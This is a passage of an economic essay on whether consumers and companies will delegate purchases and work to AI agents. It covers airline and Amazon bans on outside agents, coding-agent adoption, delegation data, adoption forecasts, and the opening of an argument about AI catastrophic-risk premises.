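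United Airlines' ban on AI agents applies even when a person approves the agent's actions. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new definition, which covers software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". The definition also mentions software that only searches for flights. Schlappig, who writes about airline loyalty schemes, thinks the wording could cover the tools people use to find seats they can book with miles.

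United gave two reasons. First, passengers who share their passwords with an agent expose personal information, and the agent may buy things or spend miles by mistake. Second, the law requires passengers to confirm personally at check-in that their bags contain nothing dangerous, and United argues that a program cannot do this for them.

The security worry is reasonable, and CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) notes that an agent needs payment details and other personal information to make a booking. But this worry supports rules about how agents log in and pay at least as well as it supports a ban. The legal argument covers only part of the ban, since a rule about what a passenger must confirm at check-in is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in but has no obvious bearing on who chooses the flight.

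The third reason is commercial. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, does not want agents to become a new layer between the airline and its passengers, as online travel agencies did a generation ago. Kirby also objects to the cost of answering the agents' searches. This account is second-hand, but it fits how airlines have treated travel agents since 1995.

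United's ban matters to travellers even if the airline rarely enforces it, because United has reserved the right to cancel any booking an agent makes. If it cancelled one in ten of these bookings and each cancellation cost the passenger $300, the expected loss on a routine flight would rise by $30, which is more than the agent saves. A cautious traveller would then book by hand, even if they liked agents.

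Other airlines have chosen differently. Cross reports that Southwest lets ChatGPT users browse its flights, then sends them to its own website to make the booking themselves. Delta keeps outside agents off its site, but its own assistant, Delta Concierge, can complete bookings and changes for customers who log in. In Britain, Meta names easyJet and the rail ticket seller Trainline among Muse's partners. GeekRadar explains that with some partners Muse can retrieve an existing booking or reorder something, while with others it only uses the website as a person would.

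Online travel agencies have more to gain than airlines from giving AI agents access, at least at first. They sell the same flights and rooms as their competitors, and a booking through an outside agent is better for them than a booking on a rival's site. Cross says the major agencies are opening up to outside AI agents, and mentions unconfirmed talks between OpenAI, Expedia and Booking.com. In March, Expedia was still saying that customers would rather book with Expedia itself. The danger for these companies is that AI agents could one day book directly with hotels, so that customers no longer need an intermediary.

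### Amazon and the shops' own agents

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent within two weeks of its launch. It cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to keep the agent off its site, then blocked it after Meta refused. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

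The dispute is older than Muse. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser with an agent that could shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon argued that an outside agent must identify itself and that a shop may turn it away. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should be able to go wherever the customer can. If Amazon is right, shoppers can use an agent only with the shop's consent, as was the case when music shops blocked BargainFinder in 1995. Under Perplexity's view, shops would have to accept agents that compare their prices with everyone else's.

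Amazon offers its own AI shopping assistant, as do Google, Walmart, Disney and Uber, according to Sataua. Walmart's is called Sparky, and Delta has its Concierge. Shahidi and colleagues call such company-supplied assistants "bowling-shoe" agents. Delta has no reason to have its assistant mention a cheaper flight on United. These products suggest that companies expect customers to want some delegation and would like to supply it themselves.

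A company's own agent could also make specialized products look more popular than they are. If Amazon, United and Delta block outside agents, a customer who wants help with an order from one of them must use that company's tools or do the work alone. Someone counting orders in 2028 might conclude that people preferred narrow assistants and websites to general agents, even though market share would again reflect which options were available.

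### Taste, ability and access

Bans do not fully explain why few people buy through agents. Walmart and Etsy both wanted Instant Checkout to work, and Etsy put millions of items on it. Shoppers were free to use it, but most looked at products in ChatGPT and then bought elsewhere or not at all. The unfinished basket accounts for some of this at Walmart. The rest looks like a reasonable preference for a shop's own page, where people can see their order history and loyalty points and find someone to complain to. This preference is only about where to complete the purchase, so a traveller who wants to book on United's site might still be glad to have an agent find the flight.

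Nor does the evidence show that people don't want agents. Ten million of them tried Muse in six weeks, when Amazon had been closed to it for most of that time. Companies also rarely go to the trouble of banning something that nobody uses. Amazon and United may have acted early as a precaution, but Kirby's complaint about the volume of automated searches suggests that the traffic was already large enough to cost money. (Searches are not bookings, and some of them may come from price-comparison companies and not from travellers' own agents.)

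Sellers are blocking agents from some of the errands that agents are best suited to. Reordering household goods from Amazon and booking a usual flight are frequent, easy to describe and not very risky. If agents can't do these, users are left with jobs such as finding a flat or disputing a bill, which come up too rarely to form a habit. Slow growth in agent use in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that consumers dislike agents, unless the largest sellers had allowed them.

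The companies that cooperate could provide a fairer test. Many Trainline customers, for example, buy the same journey every week. If Muse can complete those bookings at the ordinary price, Trainline could measure how many customers connect an account, how many let Muse book a second and a tenth ticket, and how often they change a proposed booking before approving it. A regular traveller who had approved fifty tickets in a row without changing any would have little reason to keep checking them.

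## Companies as buyers of AI agents

Travel websites may be a poor guide to what companies will buy. A traveller can book a flight alone or pay someone to do it, but a company acts only through people it pays. When an accounts department starts using an AI agent, it is usually comparing it with other ways to delegate the work, not deciding whether to delegate.

A company's finance director also sees the cost of staff time in the payroll every month, whereas travellers can overlook the evening they spent comparing fares, as Frey suggests people do. Briefing an agent and checking its work wouldn't be new kinds of work for managers either, since they already do both for their staff.

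### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

Programmers have gone furthest in replacing a tool with an agent. GitHub Copilot, a specialized tool that appeared in 2021, suggested the next few lines of code, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing. With a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the programmer describes a whole task, such as fixing a bug that logs customers out. The agent finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The programmer then reviews the result.

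Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought that models released in late 2025 had become good enough to tackle much harder coding problems. By September, Willison was calling 2026 the year that agentic engineering "really took off".

The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that companies spent $4 billion on AI for coding that year. At OpenAI, the median member of the research staff used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, and one in ten used more than $7,000, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By October the median had risen to $2,400 a day and the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

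Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reports median use of $2,400 a day per researcher. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to nearly $10 million a day, so the growth has to slow. These figures use the prices that OpenAI charges its customers, while OpenAI itself pays only to run its computers. At list price, $2,400 a day comes to about $550,000 a year for each researcher, which few other employers would pay.

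Still, programmers already had a good specialized tool that left every decision to them, and many adopted agents as soon as the agents could do the work. Nothing comparable happened in travel. Programmers also have advantages over travellers. Their agents work on the company's own code, where no outside business can block them as an airline or shop might, and the employer pays for them. Software teams keep every earlier version of their code, so a programmer can undo a bad change in seconds. Shneiderman wanted computer users to be able to reverse their own actions, and programmers can also reverse the agent's.

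Programmers don't need to trust an AI agent to use it. The investor Tunguz cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them. Two thirds complained of code that was "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took longer than writing it themselves. Low trust in a survey of shoppers may likewise be a poor predictor of whether they would use an agent, if they could check its work as easily as a programmer can.

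### How much the agents finish alone

AI companies are among the heaviest users of agents, and their own figures show how much help the agents still need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The table lists OpenAI's estimates alongside figures from two competitors.

| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated research tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed unaided | 46% (23% in March) |
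| OpenAI, October 2026 | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 35% (13% in March) |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude "led", weighted by human working time | 26% (under 1% in February) |
| Google DeepMind, reported in October 2026 | Code changes that no person steered or contributed to | About 12% |

The DeepMind figure comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The figure doesn't show that DeepMind's agents are worse than OpenAI's, because a single comment from an engineer could put a change among the 88%, while OpenAI counted only the tasks its researchers had chosen to hand over.

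That choice also affects OpenAI's trend. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. It also explains that Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Anthropic measures this partly by Claude's own ratings.

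Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves its models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). RAND's growth model assumed that each agent could replace at least one average worker, which these agents cannot yet do.

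A company can nevertheless save money with an agent that fails more than half the time. Suppose that a task would take an employee three hours and that each hour costs the company $100. The agent costs $25 to run, and the employee spends half an hour, worth $50, on briefing it and checking the result. When the agent fails, the employee does the whole task by hand. (All of these numbers are invented except the success rates.)

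| | Average cost of the task |
|---|---|
| Employee alone | $300 |
| Agent that succeeds 25% of the time | $75 + 75% of $300 = **$300** |
| Agent that succeeds 46% of the time | $75 + 54% of $300 = **$237** |
| Agent that succeeds 79% of the time | $75 + 21% of $300 = **$138** |

The agent saves the company money if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. In the routine flight example, by contrast, the agent had to get fewer than 11% of trips wrong, because the traveller found the mistake only after paying for the ticket. The company loses this advantage if its check is unreliable. If an error that slips through costs $2,000, one extra error in every 32 tasks would cancel out the $63 per task that the company saves at a 46% success rate.

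As agents do more work, people spend more of their time checking it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time on what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor the agents. Agents are also delayed, spending 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer, according to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*.

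As Amdahl's law would predict, Anthropic has an obvious reason to remove those waits, but it has kept people in charge of some decisions. The Rundown AI describes how Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. OpenAI's staff also still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

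Outside the AI companies, delegating work to agents seems to require changes to jobs as well as new software. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, which reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. Reorganizing jobs takes longer than signing up for an app, so companies may adopt agents slowly even when they have good reasons to use them.

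### What Anthropic counts as delegation

The Anthropic Economic Index gives a broader view of how people divide work with an AI system. For each edition, software classifies a large sample of conversations with Claude without revealing what any one person wrote. Anthropic mainly distinguishes between collaborating with Claude, which it calls augmentation, and delegating to it, which it calls automation.

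Two types of conversation count as automation. In "directive" use, someone asks for a piece of work, such as a translation, and takes the result. In a "feedback loop", the person sends the work back for changes, such as making an email more casual. Conversations count as augmentation when people develop a piece of work with Claude, ask it to check something they have done, or try to learn.

Automation in this sense is broader than delegation. If a manager has Claude translate a contract, the index would count that as automation, even though the manager still decides whether to sign and Claude takes no action outside the conversation.

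In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai website. (The API lets a company's own software call Claude.) By February 2026, the automated share had fallen sharply in the API and slightly on the website, according to the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026).

This doesn't necessarily mean that businesses became less willing to delegate. Programming was moving from the website to Claude Code, which splits a job into many small API calls that the index labels as separate tasks. Meanwhile, two highly automated kinds of work at least doubled their share of API use in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

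The latest edition, from June 2026, compares Anthropic's products (Anthropic, 2026). People who produced a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat or office products typically went through 13 rounds of conversation with Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and the difference persisted when both products used the same model.

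People may choose Claude Code because they want to delegate. But the finding also suggests that a product's design affects how much people delegate, so low delegation in a chat window is weak evidence that its users would refuse an agent.

In the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a single instruction, and more likely to work through it in stages. Their conversations were also more successful. These longer-term users may just bring harder problems, but the June edition offers similar evidence. Conversations about work typical of high-wage occupations contained about 1.5 times as many user turns as those about low-wage work. People still seem to find it worthwhile to stay involved when the work is valuable.

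### Real projects from freelancers

Most companies also buy work from outsiders. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether an AI agent could do this work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design and video production. The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human judges decide whether it is at least as good as what the paid professional delivered.

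The best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that companies could replace 41.3% of their freelancers, because someone would have to separate the good work from the rest. That takes longer for a set of architectural drawings than for a logo. The index also leaves out the work of writing a brief, since each project comes with one that a client has already written. The test is still realistic for a company that already writes such briefs for freelancers, but less so for the couple who don't know what they want from a hotel in Lisbon.

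Rothschild complains in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that researchers often judge agents against near-perfect standards instead of the people they might replace. The Remote Labor Index mostly avoids this problem, but it still favours people a little because it compares agents with freelancers who finished the job, while clients also hire some who miss the deadline or give up.

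### General models inside specialized products

Whether companies prefer specialized products is a separate question. Menlo Ventures broke down the roughly $19 billion that companies spent on AI applications in 2025 as follows.

| Kind of product | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| General products for any employee, such as ChatGPT Enterprise | $8.4 billion |
| Products for one department, more than half of it for coding | $7.3 billion |
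| Products for one industry, such as law or medicine | $3.5 billion |

Health care accounted for about $1.5 billion of the spending in the last row. General products sold best in 2025, but 86% of the spending in the first row went to assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot, which answered employees' questions and left them to act on the answers. About 10% went to platforms for building agents. These figures are a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

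There is a similar gap in revenue between individual products. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, announced in August 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. The annualized revenue of Claude Code, which is built for programming but can also write a blog post, passed $1 billion that November. Law firms are a smaller market than software companies, so the gap doesn't show that lawyers prefer a general product.

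Revenue is also a poor way to separate the two kinds of product, because specialized products often run on general models. Harvey, which sells a specialized product to law firms, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so part of what the firms pay goes to companies that make general models. In customer service, the Economic Index found many automated conversations about bills and payments in Anthropic's API traffic. A customer who asks an online shop about a refund may be using a program that only handles refunds but runs on Claude.

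Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried to specialize the model itself. It trained BloombergGPT (Wu et al., *BloombergGPT*, 2023), a model with 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. About half of the training text was financial, including company filings and decades of Bloomberg's own news. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

GPT-4 came out in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that required calculations from companies' financial reports, GPT-4 scored 76% and BloombergGPT scored 43%. BloombergGPT remained competitive at picking out the names of people and companies in financial documents. GPT-4 probably cost far more to train, so the comparison doesn't show whether general or specialized training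 works better for the same money. But buyers don't need the training costs to be equal, and OpenAI, unlike Bloomberg, could spread its costs over customers in every industry.

Harvey had a similar experience. In 2024 it published a test of legal work on which its system beat the general models of the time. Less than a year later, it reported that seven general models had overtaken that system. Harvey then offered its customers a choice of models and kept the parts of its product that the models lacked, such as connections to legal databases and tools designed around how law firms work.

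A specialized product can therefore survive without a specialized model, but its maker has to compete with the company that supplies its model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 configured for legal research.

OpenAI has also tried several ways of giving its general agents narrower jobs. Its Frontier platform helps large companies run "fleets" of agents connected to their existing systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a team sets up for repeated work, such as preparing a weekly report. These workspace agents run on Codex, the same system that programmers use. Administrators decide who can create them and which tools the agents can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*.

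In September, OpenAI previewed specialist dots, AI agents that each do one defined job. A specialist dot has its own identity and credentials, whereas the consumer version uses its owner's accounts. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI tested specialist dots on its own procurement and invoices. Customers begin with a small pilot, in which OpenAI's engineers help define each dot's responsibilities.

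An employer has good reasons to restrict an agent that could do much more. A company that wants a dot to process invoices can first test it on 10,000 old ones whose right answers it already knows. It can give the dot access only to the invoice system, and it can look up later what the dot did. OpenAI builds a general agent, and the employer narrows it before it starts work. Because a company can turn one general model into many narrow agents at little cost, this evidence supports both Bostrom's argument that nobody can write special software for every task and the argument that buyers want something they can test.

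Companies are creating such agents in large numbers, but it is hard to tell how many are useful. Microsoft (2026) says that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for keeping track of them. Registering an agent doesn't mean that anyone uses it. According to Microsoft, the questions its customers now face include who owns each agent, what risks it carries and whether it is worth the cost.

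### Business trips and holidays

Travel is a useful test because companies and consumers buy the same flights. PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Pack a Threat for Travel Aggregators* summarizes an investigation in which Skift, a travel news company, found that only 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let AI book a trip. Business travel was ahead, which Skift attributed to the travel policies, approval systems and expense software that companies already had.

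Each of these reduces a burden that a family booking a holiday faces. A company can brief the agent once, by writing a travel policy. If the policy takes 100 hours to write and covers 5,000 trips, that is just over a minute per trip. The policy might require economy class on flights under six hours, cap hotels at $250 a night and allow only certain airlines. A program can check a proposed booking against rules like these, so a manager needs to look only at the exceptions. A family's preferences for its holiday are rarely so simple, and nobody has written them down.

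Spending limits also cap the loss from a mistake. If the agent books the wrong hotel, the company pays, but it can treat the loss as one of many small expenses across thousands of trips, while a family that loses $1,000 on its only holiday of the year can't spread the loss this way. Skift considers the lack of clear rules about who pays for such errors the main obstacle to wider use by consumers. A company can agree with its supplier on who pays, by contract, before the first booking.

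Business travellers are also used to having someone else book their trips. Many employers required them to use a travel agency long after families had switched to websites, so an AI agent would replace the agency and would not take away a choice the travellers had been making themselves. Where employers decide how trips are booked, a move to AI agents would reveal little about what the passengers want.

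These advantages don't solve the problem of access, since United's ban on AI agents makes no exception for business passengers. But a large employer that buys thousands of tickets a year can ask for permission to use an agent when it negotiates fares, while a single traveller doesn't buy enough to bargain.

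## What the record implies for forecasts of adoption

Anyone who predicts the adoption of AI agents from what happened to travel agents is relying on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be a guide. Travel, investing, home sales and tax returns make a weak reference class because there are only four of them and they aren't independent. The web reached all four industries in the United States within a few years, so something peculiar to it, such as its reliance on advertising, could have favoured self-service in every case.

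The sample is further skewed toward famous cases. People cite travel agents because so many lost their jobs, and few people write about trades whose customers kept delegating as before. Home sales and tax returns offset this bias a little, since most customers kept paying someone to handle them. The sample also reflects American conditions. A Swede who approves a completed tax return by text message doesn't face the usual American choice between TurboTax and a paid preparer.

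The record's most serious weakness as evidence is that delegating nearly always meant paying a person. Predicting that customers will refuse AI agents because they left human agents is therefore mostly extrapolating from the price of labour. The main exceptions are index funds and target-date funds, where a cheap rule replaced an expensive manager.

The record still supports three conclusions. People will do an hour of work to avoid a modest, visible fee, as customers of discount brokers did before the web and travellers did after it. Sellers can push customers towards or away from a delegate, as they did in older cases and as Amazon and United did in 2026. People also tend to leave a delegate in charge once it is running, though the best evidence comes from a single product, the target-date fund.

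The record does not support the claim that people generally prefer to do things themselves. Probabilities calculated by counting industries are also unreliable, because they depend on which industries someone chose to count.

### Predictions for four kinds of task

The predictions below assume that AI agents cost little, make few mistakes and have the seller's permission. Each percentage is a rough estimate of the chance that an arrangement will be the most common one among people who use AI for the task at the end of 2030.

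| Kind of task | Example | Most likely arrangement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and cheap to check | Reordering detergent | Full delegation under a standing rule | 60% |
| Costly and rare | A three-week family trip | Delegation with an approval step | 70% |
| Enjoyable to choose | Clothes or a sofa | Self-service, with advice from AI | 85% |
| Repeated within a firm | Processing invoices | Full delegation within set limits | 75% |

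For routine purchases, approving each of an agent's orders soon costs more than it saves. If checking an order takes a minute of the shopper's time, worth 50 cents, and a wrong order costs $10 to fix, then checking is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than 5% of orders wrong. Many people already delegate such purchases to a much simpler program, Amazon's Subscribe & Save, which sends the same product again on a schedule. *The automation curve in agentic commerce* (Mahajan, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 23% of American Amazon shoppers had at least one active Subscribe & Save order in 2024.

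These subscribers compare products on a screen once and then stop choosing, and they get a discount. Alexa owners, by contrast, rarely bought by voice from the same shop. This suggests that people will delegate repeat purchases sooner than the first choice of product. The probability is only 60% because companies that sell agents may keep requiring customers' approval to protect themselves.

Forecasters disagree about whether shoppers will delegate expensive purchases to agents first. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that they will, because an agent saves hours on a $2,000 computer but only a minute on a packet of tissues. Mahajan and colleagues at the consulting firm McKinsey expect delegation to advance fastest in groceries and other purchases that people seldom regret. For travel and electronics, they expect agents to do the research and buyers to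 make the hard trade-offs.

Sales data give Huxiu only limited support. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents' orders averaged $218 in the 2026 holiday season, compared with $98 when people bought directly. But a few large orders pull up the agents' average. Over the preceding 90 days, 72% of agents' orders were for less than $200, and only 4% were for more than $1,000. Muse, which asks its user to approve each purchase, placed 47% of the orders, so the data provide little evidence about full delegation at any price.

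People who sell homes or plan complicated trips have kept paying for help even though they could do the work themselves, so the table lists delegation as the forecast for costly, rare tasks. The forecast includes an approval step because a mistake could cost far more than the time spent checking is worth. In many cases, the delegate may still be a person who uses AI.

The prediction about enjoyable choices is the safest because it depends least on price or competence. Huxiu notes that tens of millions of people browse the Chinese shopping site Taobao every night and buy nothing. Mahajan and colleagues describe a "ceiling of delegation", the point beyond which buyers won't delegate more, even to a capable agent. Their example is a luxury handbag. The buyer may ask an agent which brands hold their value but will make the final decision alone. Someone who hates buying clothes, however, may treat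 them as a routine purchase.

Mahajan and colleagues expect businesses to be slower than consumers to start delegating purchases to agents, even though companies already delegate to employees, can test an agent on old work, and have adopted coding agents quickly. They expect a slow start because budget holders, lawyers and risk teams all have to agree, but they expect delegation to spread much further in business after that. Companies may have adopted coding agents faster because a bad code change is easier to undo than a signed contract.

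### How fast the change could come

Airline websites began to take bookings in 1996 and, with online agencies, sold 7% of tickets in 1999 and 30% in 2002. If AI agents followed the same timetable from July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, they would place about 7% of orders in 2028 and 30% in 2031. But that timetable comes from a technology that succeeded. A forecaster who had applied it from Telescript's launch in the 1990s would have made an equally confident prediction, and the predicted adoption would not have happened in the following thirty years.

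Agents may spread faster than online booking did, partly because far more people are now online. Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025) note in *The agentic commerce opportunity* that under 2% of the world's population used the internet in 1999, compared with about 68% in 2025. They also argue that agents can use the websites shops have already built for people. Forter's figures support this: in the week of Black Friday, 80% of agents' orders went through shops' ordinary pages and 20% through a special connection for agents.

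By contrast, Jason Crawford's *Big tech transitions are slow* describes how factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. To benefit more, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building, and such transitions took decades. Unlike a motor, an AI agent might do some of the rearranging itself, but it can't change an airline's contract with its passengers.

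Consumer purchases will probably move to AI agents more slowly than airline tickets moved online. Airlines gave people bonus miles and lower fares for booking online, while some of the largest sellers now refuse outside agents. Work inside companies could move faster, because the employer controls the systems and the rules.

### Published forecasts and the results so far

Schumacher and colleagues, writing for McKinsey, made the best-known forecast of purchases through agents. Bain, another consulting firm, has published a lower one. Both firms sell advice to the retailers they are warning. The table also includes a short-term forecast from the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital. The report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* gives the reasoning for the forecast, and its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the verdict.

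| Forecaster | Forecast | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | $900 billion to $1 trillion of American retail sales by 2030 | Sales of goods that agents "orchestrate" |
| Bain | $300 billion to $500 billion by 2030, or 15% to 25% of American online sales | Purchases that agents start, influence or complete |
| State of AI Report | Over 5% of a major retailer's online sales by late 2026, with $5 billion of advertising aimed at agents | Purchases that an agent completes |

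The State of AI Report graded its own forecast a miss. The other two forecasts are not due until 2030, and both are defined so broadly that they could come true while most people still make their own purchases. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, attributed about 20% of the world's online holiday sales in 2025 to the influence of AI and agents. That share is already in the middle of Bain's range for 2030, although Bain's definition is somewhat stricter because it excludes shopping that uses AI only for search.

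On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). Huxiu puts agents at 0.4% of transactions, 25 times as high, and 0.2% of their value. Those figures are hard to reconcile with its statement that agents' orders are more than twice the usual size, which should make their share of value higher than their share of transactions. The true share is uncertain, but both estimates are well under 1%.

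Growth rates look much more impressive. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, found 197 times as many agent orders in Cyber Week 2026 as in the previous year's peak season, and a sixteenfold rise in the latest 90 days. Starting from Manic's 0.016%, three more sixteenfold rises at that pace would give agents two thirds of all orders by the end of August 2027, which is implausible. Much of the growth came from Meta's launch of Muse in America, which won't be repeated.

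Meanwhile, self-service with AI advice grew from a larger base. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American shops through links from AI services rose 91% in a year. These visitors were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% the year before.

### Why good forecasts of capability don't settle the matter

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI itself would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of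 very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Another set of forecasts was more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on the same test for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Still, Todd's scoring is a good reason to distrust any prediction that agents will remain too clumsy to book a flight.

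The forecasting record is much weaker evidence about whether people will let AI agents act for them than about whether the agents will be able to. A better model gets a higher score on FrontierMath without anyone's permission, but an agent can't buy a ticket unless the traveller trusts it, the airline accepts it and someone agrees to pay for mistakes. Hardly any of the forecasts that Todd scored were about this kind of acceptance. The nearest was the share of work tasks done with help from AI, which reached 5.7% at the end of 2025 when most forecasters expected 4%, but people can get help from AI without delegating the task to it. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

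The State of AI Report's miss shows that forecasts of AI's capabilities can be too low while forecasts of its adoption are too high. In the year after it predicted a 5% share for agents, AI's progress in mathematics far exceeded most expectations, while no major retailer reported anything near 5%. This is one deliberately bold forecast, so it proves little alone. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a similar pattern in the forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, made in 2021. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its effects on society were not.

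Todd's findings are therefore a reason to expect full delegation sooner for groceries, if mistakes are the main obstacle there, but not for clothes or for flights on an airline that bans agents.

### Signs to watch

A few measurements would help settle the argument more than counts of accounts or visits would. The thresholds here are matters of judgement, but setting them in advance makes unexpected results harder to explain away.

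| Measurement | Would favour self-service | Would favour delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeat orders that agents place without individual approval, a year after users can switch approval off | Under 10% | Over 50% |
| Share of Muse accounts that buy something each month, six months after sign-up | Under 2% | Over 20% |
| Share of proposed orders that users change before approving | Over a third | Under 5% |
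| Outside agents' share of online sales at a large retailer that welcomes them, at the end of 2028 | Under 1% | Over 5% |

Meta can calculate the second figure from March 2027, when Muse's first users will have had it for six months. Amazon may already have something close to the first. Its assistant Rufus can buy a product automatically when the price falls to a level the customer set, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. In late 2025, Amazon credited Rufus with about $10 billion in extra annual sales, but that total includes purchases customers made themselves after asking for advice.

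Two other events would show whether law and access are holding agents back. The State of AI Report predicts that by late 2027 Visa or Mastercard will adopt a rule on who is liable for agents' purchases, and that an American state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. If both happen and agents' share of orders barely moves, that will suggest that people don't want to delegate, rather than that sellers are keeping agents out.

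None of these measurements shows whether buyers prefer general products to specialized ones. Forter's breakdown by agent is more useful. In the last week of November, three general products, Muse, Grok and ChatGPT, placed 90% of agents' orders. If a travel-only agent took a large share of flight bookings from them on sites open to both, that would be the best evidence yet that buyers want a specialist even when they delegate the booking.

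## What the record implies for risk

Someone who expects buyers to go on choosing tools could draw a comforting conclusion about the danger from AI:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it pursues goals through its own actions.
2. Buyers prefer tools, which leave the final action to them.
3. Developers build what buyers want, so they will build few dangerous systems.

If this is right, the "Incentives" premise in Carlsmith's argument is false. But the record supports the claim about buyers only for some purchases, and developers can have reasons to build agents even where buyers don't want them.

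An AI usually has to act to do great harm by itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances, and a program that can only reorder detergent has very few. But a person can supply the missing actions. Someone could ask a program that only gives advice how to build a weapon, then follow its instructions. So the claim that an AI has to act to do great harm covers accidents in which people lose control of it, but not misuse.

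The evidence on buyers is mixed. Savers left trillions of dollars in target-date funds, and programmers who already had a good tool, GitHub Copilot, moved on to agents. Self-service seems most likely to last in clothes and furniture, where a catastrophe is unlikely to start.

### Systems that shoppers never see

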